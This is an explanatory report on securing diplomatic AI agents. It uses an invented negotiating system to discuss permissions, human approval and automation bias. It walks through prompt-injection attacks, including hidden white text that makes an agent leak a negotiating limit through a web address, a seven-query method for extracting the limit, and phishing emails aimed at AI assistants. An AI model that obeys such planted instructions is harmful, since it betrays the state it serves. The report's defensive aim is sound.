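# Protecting Diplomatic AI from Manipulation and Reverse Engineering

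## What a diplomatic AI is and who would attack it

A diplomatic AI is an artificial intelligence system that advises, negotiates or acts for a state in foreign affairs. The simplest are chatbots that help diplomats draft speeches and summarise cables, the confidential reports that embassies send home. More ambitious designs would assess negotiating offers, write to other governments or make payments. Most diplomatic AIs need information that a foreign ministry normally guards, and some need the power to act in its name. A hostile government that gained access to that information or power would otherwise have to obtain it by bribing, bugging or persuading human officials.

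Attacks on these systems take two broad forms. Manipulation makes the system say or do something its owner does not want. Reverse engineering lets an outsider work out how the system behaves or what it knows, from its answers or from a stolen copy. Ministries can counter part of the threat with ordinary computer security, such as good passwords, prompt updates and locked server rooms. The rest of the threat is less familiar, because an AI model takes in text that strangers wrote and may change its behaviour as a result.

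### The parts of a diplomatic AI

An example makes the vocabulary easier. Arden, an invented coastal state, is negotiating fishing rights with its neighbour Belmark, and its foreign ministry runs a system named Chancery to help. (The names and every figure about Arden are illustrations.)

Chancery is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model in private, question it without limit and search for inputs that make it misbehave. Arden bought an already trained model from a supplier and trained it a little further on records of old negotiations.

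A model alone produces only text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act through tools. Chancery can read and send email from the delegation's mailbox, search a library of cables and position papers, browse the public web, and pay the delegation's expenses up to €5,000 at a time. One of the position papers gives Arden's reservation value, the worst deal it should accept, which is a quota of 30,000 tonnes of cod a year. Arden would be better off with no deal than with a smaller quota.

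Suppose Belmark's delegation emails a new draft of the quota clause. Chancery's software combines the email with the ministry's standing instructions and passes the text to the model. The model responds with a request to search the library for Belmark's earlier offers. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats, perhaps a dozen times, until the model produces a reply to Belmark, which a diplomat reads and approves. By then the text contains the ministry's orders, its secrets and its opponent's words, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should treat as instructions.

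A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it or take information from it. Chancery's is wide. Belmark, or anyone else with the address, can write to the mailbox. Strangers publish the web pages that Chancery reads. A disloyal clerk could file a false document in the library. Someone at the supplier could tamper with the model before delivery or in a later update, and a thief could copy the weights from a server. Belmark can also infer Arden's limit without breaking in, by making a series of offers and watching how the replies change.

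### Five levels of automation

How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on what the ministry lets the system decide. In *Automatic Diplomatic*, Rohan Selva-Radov (2023) proposed a scale for this, modelled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists human diplomats | Drafts letters or suggests a strategy for trade talks when asked |
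| 2 | Automates some aspects of diplomacy | Negotiates a prisoner exchange or arranges the expulsion of diplomats |
| 3 | Automates peacetime diplomacy under human oversight | Picks from options that people have set, such as no action, expulsions or sanctions, to meet a narrow goal |
| 4 | Automates peacetime diplomacy fully | Chooses and carries out any policy short of war to meet a broad goal |
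| 5 | Automates all diplomacy | Can also declare war |

Chancery is at Level 1 as long as a diplomat approves each reply. If the ministry let it settle the cod quota with Belmark on its own, it would move to Level 2.

Selva-Radov argues that giving an AI access to a state's economic, diplomatic and perhaps military resources would give hostile states and non-state groups new ways to attack, and that such systems would "inevitably be a target for manipulation or reverse engineering". The essay links these attacks to the grey zone, meaning hostile acts between states that stay below open armed conflict. The rules there are vague, and a victim can easily misjudge how forcefully to respond.

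The essay gives this claim only a few sentences and no cases, so the claim depends on attackers' incentives, which are strong. Attackers put more effort into more valuable targets, and a system that can spend a state's money or commit the state to a deal is a valuable target. But the five levels measure only what a system may decide, and a defender also has to consider what information it can access. Chancery is at the bottom of the scale, yet it holds Arden's reservation value, which would be very useful to Belmark. A Level 2 system that scheduled routine meetings and had no access to secrets would be a less attractive target. Human approval also doesn't make a manipulated Level 1 system harmless, since a diplomat who trusts its bad advice will carry it out.

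### Systems in use

StateChat, the US State Department's in-house chatbot, is a clear case of Level 1. The department deployed it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026) reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) reports that StateChat uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft, and that the department planned to have it help choose who sits on promotion panels. That is personnel work, not diplomacy, but a foreign intelligence service might well care who rises in the US diplomatic corps.

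The department is now adding agents. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said the work was "at an exploration stage". One candidate task was moving thousands of diplomats and their families between posts, which involves dozens of computer systems. Ritualo said that agents might stress-test policies but would not make foreign policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026). By October the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to US government computing, was putting $17.3 million into agents at the department. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) lists their uses as help-desk work, research and scenario planning, and adds that employees will be able to build their own agents. The fund promises that a person will review every automated decision.

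With that promise, the department stays at Level 1, but its attack surface still grows. The fund justifies the project on the grounds that staff cannot yet connect the systems they work with. Every such connection gives an intruder in one system a possible route into another. Agents that employees build for themselves are even harder to track.

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) receives about 100,000 written enquiries a year from citizens abroad, on matters such as lost passports and weddings. Accounts differ on how the AI tool that handles them works. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes a language model that drafts replies for officers to approve or edit. According to the government's own description, reproduced in Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage*, the model matches each enquiry to a reply that officials have already written and approved. The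 government is the better authority on its own tool. The difference matters for security because an attacker who fools a matching tool can make it pick the wrong approved reply, while one who fools a drafting tool might get it to produce a new statement in the ministry's name.

Selva-Radov's examples of Level 2 are prisoner exchanges and expulsions. Read literally, the level could also cover a tool that gives citizens guidance directly, but advice about a lost passport commits the state to very little.

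A second British tool processes outsiders' words when they first reach the ministry. According to the FCDO's published record, it sorts incoming letters, including those from the public, predicts several details of each case and sometimes enters them in the case management system. Anyone who can send a letter or email can therefore put text in front of it. The ministry gives less detail about more sensitive work. In January 2025, the minister Catherine West told Parliament that officials use AI tools for "information analysis and national security activities" (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2025).

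Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in 2024 to deliver official statements on consular matters. Slunkin presents this as a way to free human press officers for other work. Nothing public suggests that the software decides policy, so Shi also belongs at Level 1, if it fits the scale at all. Shi is particularly vulnerable to forgery because its real videos are also synthetic, so looking artificial would not make a fake one suspicious.

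No public evidence shows that any state has gone beyond Level 1 in negotiation or policy. Selva-Radov found the same in 2023, when the available example was IBM's Watson software helping trade negotiators. In December 2025, Slunkin still described AI as a tool that diplomats use. In November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev spoke of using it to prepare for talks, according to APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026).

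The public record may be a poor guide here. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out that states have strategic reasons to hide which tasks, data and models they use, and that their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet. They write that "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". Outsiders would find little evidence of a secret system at Level 2.

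### Attackers compared

Foreign ministries have always had several kinds of enemy, and which defences work depends partly on the kind. The table gives typical cases, but individual groups vary a good deal.

| Attacker | Aim | Money | Patience | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Learn a rival's limits and plans; steer its decisions | Large budgets | Years | Insiders, suppliers, intercepted messages, and their own diplomats' normal contact with the target |
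| Criminals | Ransom, fraud, documents to sell | Varies, but the attack must pay | Days to months | Stolen or purchased passwords |
| Activists | Publicity, leaks, embarrassment | Small | Bursts around an event | Public channels, sometimes a sympathetic employee |
| Armed groups | Wreck talks, or learn what the other side will concede | Varies widely | As long as the conflict lasts | Intermediaries, sometimes a seat at the talks |
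| Hired hackers | Whatever the client wants | The client's | The length of the contract | Technical skill and break-ins ready for sale |

If a criminal gang broke into Chancery, it would probably go for the payment tool, and the €5,000 limit would make the attack much less profitable. The limit wouldn't deter Belmark's intelligence service, which wants one number, 30,000. Belmark would prefer that nobody in Arden learned of the theft, because Arden would change its position if it found out. Belmark might also be content with a very small manipulation, such as making Chancery's advice slightly too generous in every round of talks. Activists want publicity, so they would consider it a success to get a single absurd email sent from Chancery to Belmark and passed to a newspaper.

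Hired hackers make these categories hard to separate. They let an armed group or a small state buy skills it lacks, and they make it easier for whoever ordered an attack to deny involvement. Criminals can play a similar part without being hired, if they steal a ministry's files for profit and a government turns out to be the best buyer.

### What cheap AI tools have changed

Probing a target for months used to be expensive because it meant paying people to do the work. AI is lowering that cost. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out a hacking operation. Its makers intended it for red teaming, which means attacking a system with the owner's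 permission to test it.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency also found that the resulting agents work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. Within minutes, an agent can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection between two programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

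The agency also reports that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness and that the tools give them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It describes their activity as "noisy", meaning easy to detect, although later versions may be stealthier. Standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Lawfare describes independent tests that found similar limits in Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model. It performed competitively on structured hacking tasks but was weaker than the best closed models of the time at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Open models have improved since then.

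On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, which conducts diplomacy on a large scale and handles trade policy for the European Union, detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated" campaign against it. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, medical reimbursements and translation services. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, adds that investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attacker was still unknown when the Commission confirmed the attack in November, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. The attacker reportedly used Artex, a free hacking platform. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so its use does little to identify the attacker.

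For Arden, this means that even a small activist group could afford to have agents test every server, password and connection around Chancery, day and night. The group would still lack much of what Belmark has: a source inside the ministry, a hold over a supplier, or enough knowledge of fisheries diplomacy to recognise a reservation value and exploit it. Cheap agents therefore threaten the ordinary computer systems around a diplomatic AI first. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In a separate assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC expects intrusion tools to spread to more state and non-state groups, and targets to multiply because organisations are building AI into more of their systems.

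### How much evidence there is

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, expects governments' AI advisers to be among those targets. He told a Harvard panel that once an AI is in a position to make recommendations to a government, "that means it will be hacked" (Harvard Gazette, *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, February 2026). Selva-Radov's argument starts from an AI with access to state resources, while Schneier's applies to any AI that advises a government, including every Level 1 system whose advice reaches policymakers.

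Schneier's reasons were that governments have long hacked one another's power grids and databases, and that Russian operations already tamper with the data that AI models learn from. Both are good reasons to expect attacks on governments' AI advisers, but neither is an example of one. As far as public reporting up to early December 2026 shows, no government has confirmed an attack by another state on a negotiating AI. The Commission case is similar in some respects, but the attackers used AI against a diplomatic institution's personnel systems, and no diplomatic AI is known to have been involved. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because few such systems exist, a skilled intruder would try to leave no sign, and a ministry that discovered a manipulated AI adviser would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

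Few studies fill this gap. Pozniak and Sania searched a collection of records from 2018 to April 2026 for studies that evaluate AI on foreign policy tasks. They screened 79,954 records by matching key terms in titles and abstracts, then examined the 1,370 strongest candidates with the help of language models. Twelve papers qualified, about 0.015% of the total. To check for misses, they also examined 500 records that the search terms would have excluded, and found none that qualified.

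Only five of the twelve papers test AI on real matters of statecraft, such as territorial disputes or the risk of escalation in a crisis. The other seven use games as stand-ins, mostly the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. None of the five titles mentions an attacker. Another 413 papers cover related subjects, especially cyber operations and general negotiation.

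Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that their count has limits. They did not read full texts for the main screening, and governments or their suppliers may have classified evaluations. They also counted evaluations of every kind, so the number of security studies among the twelve is smaller and may be close to zero.

Much of the evidence on how to protect a diplomatic AI therefore comes from commercial agents, laboratory experiments, games and conventional hacking. Some of it carries over well. If hidden text in an email can redirect a company's agent, it can probably redirect a ministry's, because both process email in the same way. Bargaining experiments are a less certain guide because they usually score only one or two quantities, such as price. A state may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its leaders' political survival at once, against an opponent that deliberately misrepresents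 what it wants.

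## Deciding what the system may see and do

A defender can't assume that every attack will fail, so the first job is to limit what a successful one could achieve. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026), a guide for organisations that use agents, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something independent has to make another decision. For Chancery, this is more than the €5,000 at which Arden capped each payment. Arden set no daily total, so a hijacked Chancery could repeat the payment until the delegation's account was empty.

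### Listing what the system can reach

An inventory should start from the accounts, passwords and connections that the system holds, because these determine what it can do, regardless of its intended role. For each one, the ministry separately records what the system can read, what it can recommend to officials, what it can say in the state's name, and what it can do directly. An attacker exploits each power differently, for example by using read access to obtain secrets or the power to recommend to influence officials who trust the system's advice.

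Under Arden's procedure, Chancery drafts replies and a diplomat approves them, but Chancery's account can also send email. If only its written instructions tell it to wait for approval, a manipulated Chancery could send a message to Belmark without approval. The inventory should therefore list official speech among Chancery's powers, rather than only the power to recommend, until the mail server blocks messages that no diplomat has approved.

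For each entry, OpenAI also suggests asking who outside the organisation can influence the agent's choices, which effects would be irreversible or hard to detect afterwards, and which permissions become dangerous in combination, as access to secrets does when the agent can also send messages. The answers can change without anyone in the ministry deciding to change them, because a supplier's update may let a connection edit records that it previously only read. Each agent that employees build for themselves, as the US State Department plans to allow, needs its own entry.

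### Claimed and actual authority

Official announcements are a poor basis for an inventory, as Albania's Diella shows. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot on the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella is a domestic system, but it is relevant here because Albania claimed to have put an AI in charge of state purchasing. Anliker reported in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that Diella's job was to compare bids independently, and that Rama said it would help make tenders "100% corruption-free".

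Diella legally held no such office. The German broadcaster DW reports that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that a decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, reports that the economy minister was aiming to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, which is hard to reconcile with an AI already running it.

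JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message in November 2026. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, for the new system. The video is official speech, but no public evidence shows that Diella awards contracts, and outsiders can't tell how far it influences the officials who do. After Diella's debut as minister, DW found that the government had given no details of its training data, code or human supervision.

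The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation doesn't show that anyone tampered with the software. But whoever can change a system's settings can use all its powers, so an inventory should name those people too.

### What an attacker gains

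The next step is to ask what each power would be worth to an attacker, and whether the owner could repair the damage.

| Resource | What an attacker gains | Can the owner undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Money, or a transfer that embarrasses the state | Sometimes, if the ministry alerts the bank quickly |
| Procurement | A contract for a chosen supplier, perhaps with access to ministry computers | Partly; cancelling is slow, and the supplier may already have copied data |
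| Sanctions | Relief for a sanctioned firm, or a quarrel between allies | The state can reverse the decision, but not all the lost business |
| Trade offers | Better terms | The state can withdraw an offer, but has revealed what it would consider |
| Cables | Frank assessments and the names of confidential contacts | No |
| Negotiating limits | The worst deal the state would accept | Rarely |
| Official messages | A false promise, threat or insult in the state's name | A retraction helps if it arrives before the other side reacts |
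| Intelligence | Knowledge of sources, or a chance to plant a false picture | Analysts can correct false reports, but exposed sources stay exposed |
| Military planning | Warning of an operation, or a flawed plan | Planners can start again, if they learn of the breach in time |
| Use of force | An attack that the state's leaders did not choose | No |

The damage from a leaked negotiating limit is especially hard to repair. If a thief steals a password, the ministry can issue another. Arden's limit of 30,000 tonnes reflects how well its fishing industry would do without a deal, so Arden can't change it by editing a document. Suppose Arden would otherwise have obtained 38,000 tonnes. If Belmark learned the limit and refused to offer more, Arden would lose 8,000 tonnes a year for as long as the agreement lasted. (These figures are illustrations.) Letting Chancery read one position paper is therefore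 more dangerous than letting it spend €5,000.

Pozniak and Sania argue that errors in foreign policy can be catastrophic and sometimes irreversible, and that the harm grows with the power of the state using the system. This is a strong reason to keep a diplomatic AI away from military systems. A fisheries negotiator might need to know whether Belmark is likely to send patrol boats. Arden's analysts can supply that as a one-paragraph assessment, without giving Chancery the intercepted messages behind it or any connection to Arden's own boats.

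### Narrowing the permissions

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task requires. To answer Belmark's new draft of the quota clause, Chancery needs the old drafts and Belmark's earlier offers, but not every cable in the library. OpenAI recommends access that expires soon after the task ends, so a stolen password or key is useful only briefly.

Some secrets belong in a separate system. Arden could keep its reservation value in a second program, which checks a proposed deal and reports only whether it is acceptable. This works badly if Chancery can query the program freely. A hijacked Chancery could locate a limit between zero and 100,000 tonnes to the nearest thousand in seven queries, by halving the range each time. The second program should give its answers to a diplomat instead.

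Where the system must make choices, the ministry can restrict it to a fixed menu, like the three options at Level 3 of the scale in *Automatic Diplomatic*. If the software that carries out the system's decisions accepts only the listed options, an attacker can't get any other response carried out. The attacker can still push the system towards the wrong option at the worst moment, so the menu is only as safe as its most harmful option. Expelling diplomats during delicate talks, for example, could be very harmful.

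Spending caps have a similar weakness, because a payment's political effect may have little to do with its size. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. For a foreign ministry, a €200 fee paid to an authority it doesn't recognise could cause more trouble than a large hotel bill. Arden should therefore limit Chancery to approved recipients and purposes as well as amounts, and enforce those limits in the payment system, where a manipulated model can't override them.

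### The Rule of Two

Meta's engineers have turned the problem of dangerous combinations into a simple test. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these powers in the same session:

- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

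To steal data by prompt injection, which makes an AI obey text it should only read, an attacker needs a way to get the instruction in, a secret to take and a way to get the secret out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. An agent that must read outside text, handle secrets and send information out should therefore work under supervision, meaning human approval or another reliable check.

Chancery has all three, since it reads Belmark's emails, searches Arden's secrets and sends replies. Arden could remove any of them, at a price.

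| Power removed | How Chancery would work | What Arden would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads only papers that Arden's own staff wrote | Help with Belmark's emails and the public web |
| Sensitive data | Drafts and sends replies without seeing cables or position papers | Replies that reflect Arden's real priorities |
| Outside action | Reads both sides' papers but writes only to Arden's diplomats | Automatic email and payments |

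The last arrangement seems best for negotiation, but disabling the send button isn't enough to achieve it. Web browsing also sends information to outsiders, because each page request goes to the server that hosts the page, and a hijacked agent could put a secret in the address. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may visit only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself.

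Meta also allows an agent to change powers partway through a session. Chancery could research fish stocks on the web, then lose its outside connections before it opened the position papers. It must not regain them later in that session. Chancery could instead start a fresh session, but an instruction planted in Belmark's email might survive in a summary passed to the new session. Passing on only fixed items, such as the proposed tonnage and the date, would be safer.

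A more serious gap for diplomacy is that the rule doesn't cover what Meta regards as less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an agent's answer. That may be reasonable for a shopping assistant, but bad advice may be all that Belmark wants. If hidden text led Chancery to recommend giving up 2,000 tonnes, the attack could succeed without stealing a secret or sending an unauthorised email. The rule protects Arden's files and money much better than its judgement. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other defences.

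### Putting a number on exposure

Payments are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose Arden's aid agency runs an agent that makes 20 payments a day of $500,000 each, and an attack on it goes unnoticed for three days. (All the figures in this example are illustrations.) The exposure is the size of each payment, times the number per day, times the days until discovery:

$500,000 × 20 × 3 = $30 million

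Suppose every payment above $100,000 needs human approval. An attacker who avoids the approvers can send 20 payments of $100,000 a day, so the unapproved exposure over three days falls to $6 million. Detecting the attack after one day would reduce it to $2 million.

The $6 million figure depends on the limit of 20 payments a day. If nothing enforces that limit, the attacker can make 100 payments of $100,000 a day and take the full $30 million over three days. A daily cap on the total prevents this. With a cap of $500,000 a day on unapproved payments, the exposure over three days would be $1.5 million, however the attacker divided it.

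The calculation also assumes that the approvers would refuse every fraudulent request. If they wrongly approved more than one in five, an attacker limited to 20 payments a day would expect to gain more by requesting $500,000 each time than by staying below the threshold, although each refusal might expose the attack. Every legitimate payment also now needs approval, since the agent's legitimate payments are all $500,000. At ten minutes each, these approvals would take more than three hours of an official's day, or twice as much staff time with two approvers.

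### Whether human approval works

Approval is a safeguard only if people notice when the system is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

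People with the least familiarity with AI had an estimated 19% chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance peaked at 29% as familiarity increased, then fell to 22% for the most familiar. People who did well in practice rounds switched less. A ministry might conclude that a short introduction to AI could make its approvers more trusting without making them better judges. But switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well.

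*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the cases where the AI contradicted their first answer, compared with 9.0% for the public.

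Those percentages understate the risk of relying on human approval, because the total includes cases where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only cases with wrong advice, they estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The difference may reflect the cadets' training, though the study can't establish the cause. Despite that training, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Human reviewers can therefore reject a lot of useful work and still let some attacks through.

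A diplomat approving Chancery's drafts has some advantages over these participants, including expertise, colleagues to consult and more than ten seconds to decide. But a diplomat usually starts from a finished draft, whereas the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The bad advice in the test was also wrong at random, while Belmark would choose errors that looked plausible. The test didn't cover omissions, so it can't show whether people would notice an option that a manipulated system had left out.

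People also make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Such trust is sensible while a system still works as it did in testing, but an attacker who takes over the system benefits from the same trust.

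Haste probably adds to the problem, but the evidence is thin. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had seven seconds instead of ten, and the pictures hid more of the aircraft. Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds. Because the time limit and the pictures changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from haste.

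Outside the laboratory, AI is increasing the speed and volume of work. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army unit that used 20 people and the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. During the war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures don't show how often people approved a bad recommendation, but each person has far more to check.

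Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to accidents. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both the machine and the operators' established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. A rule that only tells approvers to be more suspicious, or more trusting, would prevent one kind of accident and encourage the other.

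Better procedures can help staff review the system's proposals. Diplomats could write down their own view of an important decision before opening Chancery's recommendation. OpenAI advises showing approvers the proposed effect, what it would change and where anything would be sent. For a payment, that means showing the recipient and amount recorded in the payment system rather than the agent's description of them. A ministry can also test its staff by submitting deliberately bad proposals and counting how many they approve.

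Two-person approval helps most when the two people judge separately. If each had an 18.2% chance of accepting a bad recommendation, and their errors were independent, both would accept it about 3.3% of the time. If both read the same misleading summary, their errors would not be independent, and the figure could be much closer to 18%. The second approver should therefore work from the original documents.

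### What the limits cost

Every restriction takes away something the ministry wanted from the system. Without the reservation value, Chancery can't advise on how close an offer is to Arden's limit, so a diplomat has to make that comparison, perhaps late at night while Belmark waits. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. A diplomat who gives up on Chancery and pastes a confidential cable into a public chatbot undoes much of the protection the restrictions provided.

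Arden can weigh the benefit of each permission against its risk separately. Suppose that giving Chancery access to the reservation value would improve its advice enough to gain Arden another 200 tonnes a year, and that a leak would lose Arden 8,000 tonnes a year. Access is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 2.5 percentage points. No one has good data on the size of that increase for a diplomatic AI, and it would be unwise to assume it is so small against a determined intelligence service. Letting Chancery pay approved hotels within a daily cap is an easier decision, because it saves staff time every day and Arden knows in advance the most it could lose.

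Approving emails to Belmark also takes little time, since there are only a few a day, and a false promise could do serious harm. Approving every library search would take far more time, and narrower access would protect the files better. Approvers will also be more careful if the ministry asks them to review only the few actions it can't reverse.

Crises are harder because delay does the most harm when people are hurried and likely to judge badly. A ministry can prepare by approving a short list of low-risk steps the system may take, such as acknowledging a message or proposing a call between officials, while people decide the rest.

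OpenAI suggests starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence accumulates that the limits work. This is sound advice for accidents and common crime, which tend to show up early. It is less reliable against an intelligence service, which might leave Chancery alone through a year of routine talks and attack only when the cod quota is under negotiation.

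## Stopping hidden instructions in what the system reads

Tight permissions limit what a hijacked Chancery can do, and Arden's next job is to make hijacking less likely. Attackers usually hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent should read but not obey.

### Why a model obeys text it should only read

Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases for almost 30 years. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this by sending the surname separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as a command. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent fix.

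The reason lies in how an agent such as Chancery handles an email from Belmark:

1. Chancery's software adds labels to the combined text, to show where the ministry's instructions, the diplomat's request and Belmark's email begin.
2. The model splits this text into tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. The labels become tokens too.
3. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the calculation. Nothing in the arithmetic reserves the power to give orders for the ministry's part of the text.
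4. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, and to give priority to those labelled as the operator's. That priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker can sometimes find wording that overcomes it.
5. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, the software carries it out. The software can check that the request is valid, but not whose words led to it.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into misusing its powers. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the owner can't accept the risk that remains after other precautions.

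### One note from Belmark

Suppose Belmark sends a diplomatic note with a revised quota clause attached. Someone has added a paragraph to the attachment in white letters on a white background. It is written to look like a message from Arden's own ministry, and it tells the system to search for Arden's minimum quota and then visit a web address that includes the figure, supposedly to consult a fisheries database.

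The diplomat who opens the attachment sees only the clause, but Chancery's software extracts all the text, including the white letters. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it searches the library, finds the figure of 30,000 tonnes and opens the address, and Belmark's server records the number. Chancery has sent no email, so nobody has had a chance to withhold approval. Belmark could have tried to trigger a payment instead, or to make the model recommend accepting the clause, by hiding a different paragraph.

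Arden can intervene at every stage of the note's journey.

| Stage | Safeguard | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The note arrives | The mail server checks that it really comes from Belmark | An attack by Belmark itself |
| Software extracts the text | It removes hidden text, comments and invisible characters | Instructions in plain view, such as in a long annex |
| A filter scans the text | It holds suspicious messages for a person to read | Unfamiliar wording or encrypted text |
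| Software passes the text to the model | It marks the note as untrusted | Instructions that the model follows despite the marks |
| The model reads the note | Its training favours the ministry's instructions | A small share of attacks |
| The model asks to search for Arden's limit | Software refuses, because the task doesn't require that file | Attacks that need only permitted files |
| The model asks to open the web address | Software allows only approved addresses | Bad advice, which needs no outside connection |
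| Chancery presents its advice | A diplomat compares it with the original note | Plausible errors |

The safeguards that act before or while the model reads the note make it less likely to obey the hidden paragraph, and the later ones can limit the harm if it does. David C recommends putting more effort into restrictions like those on the library search and the web address, which ordinary software enforces with fixed rules that clever wording can't change. The diplomat's final check is less dependable because plausible advice can still mislead a person.

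### Attacks in use

Attackers now write some phishing emails to deceive AI assistants as well as people. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a campaign in which a single email targeted both. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), Barracuda's sample came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. The email carried a password-protected attachment meant to infect the reader's computer or steal their passwords. It also contained hidden text meant to make the reader's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored it might go back and open it.

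Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email whose hidden text could lead an assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. The attack requires no tools, so even a chatbot that only summarises a diplomat's inbox is exposed. Barracuda's recommendations include removing hidden elements before text reaches the AI, checking the AI's output, and requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details.

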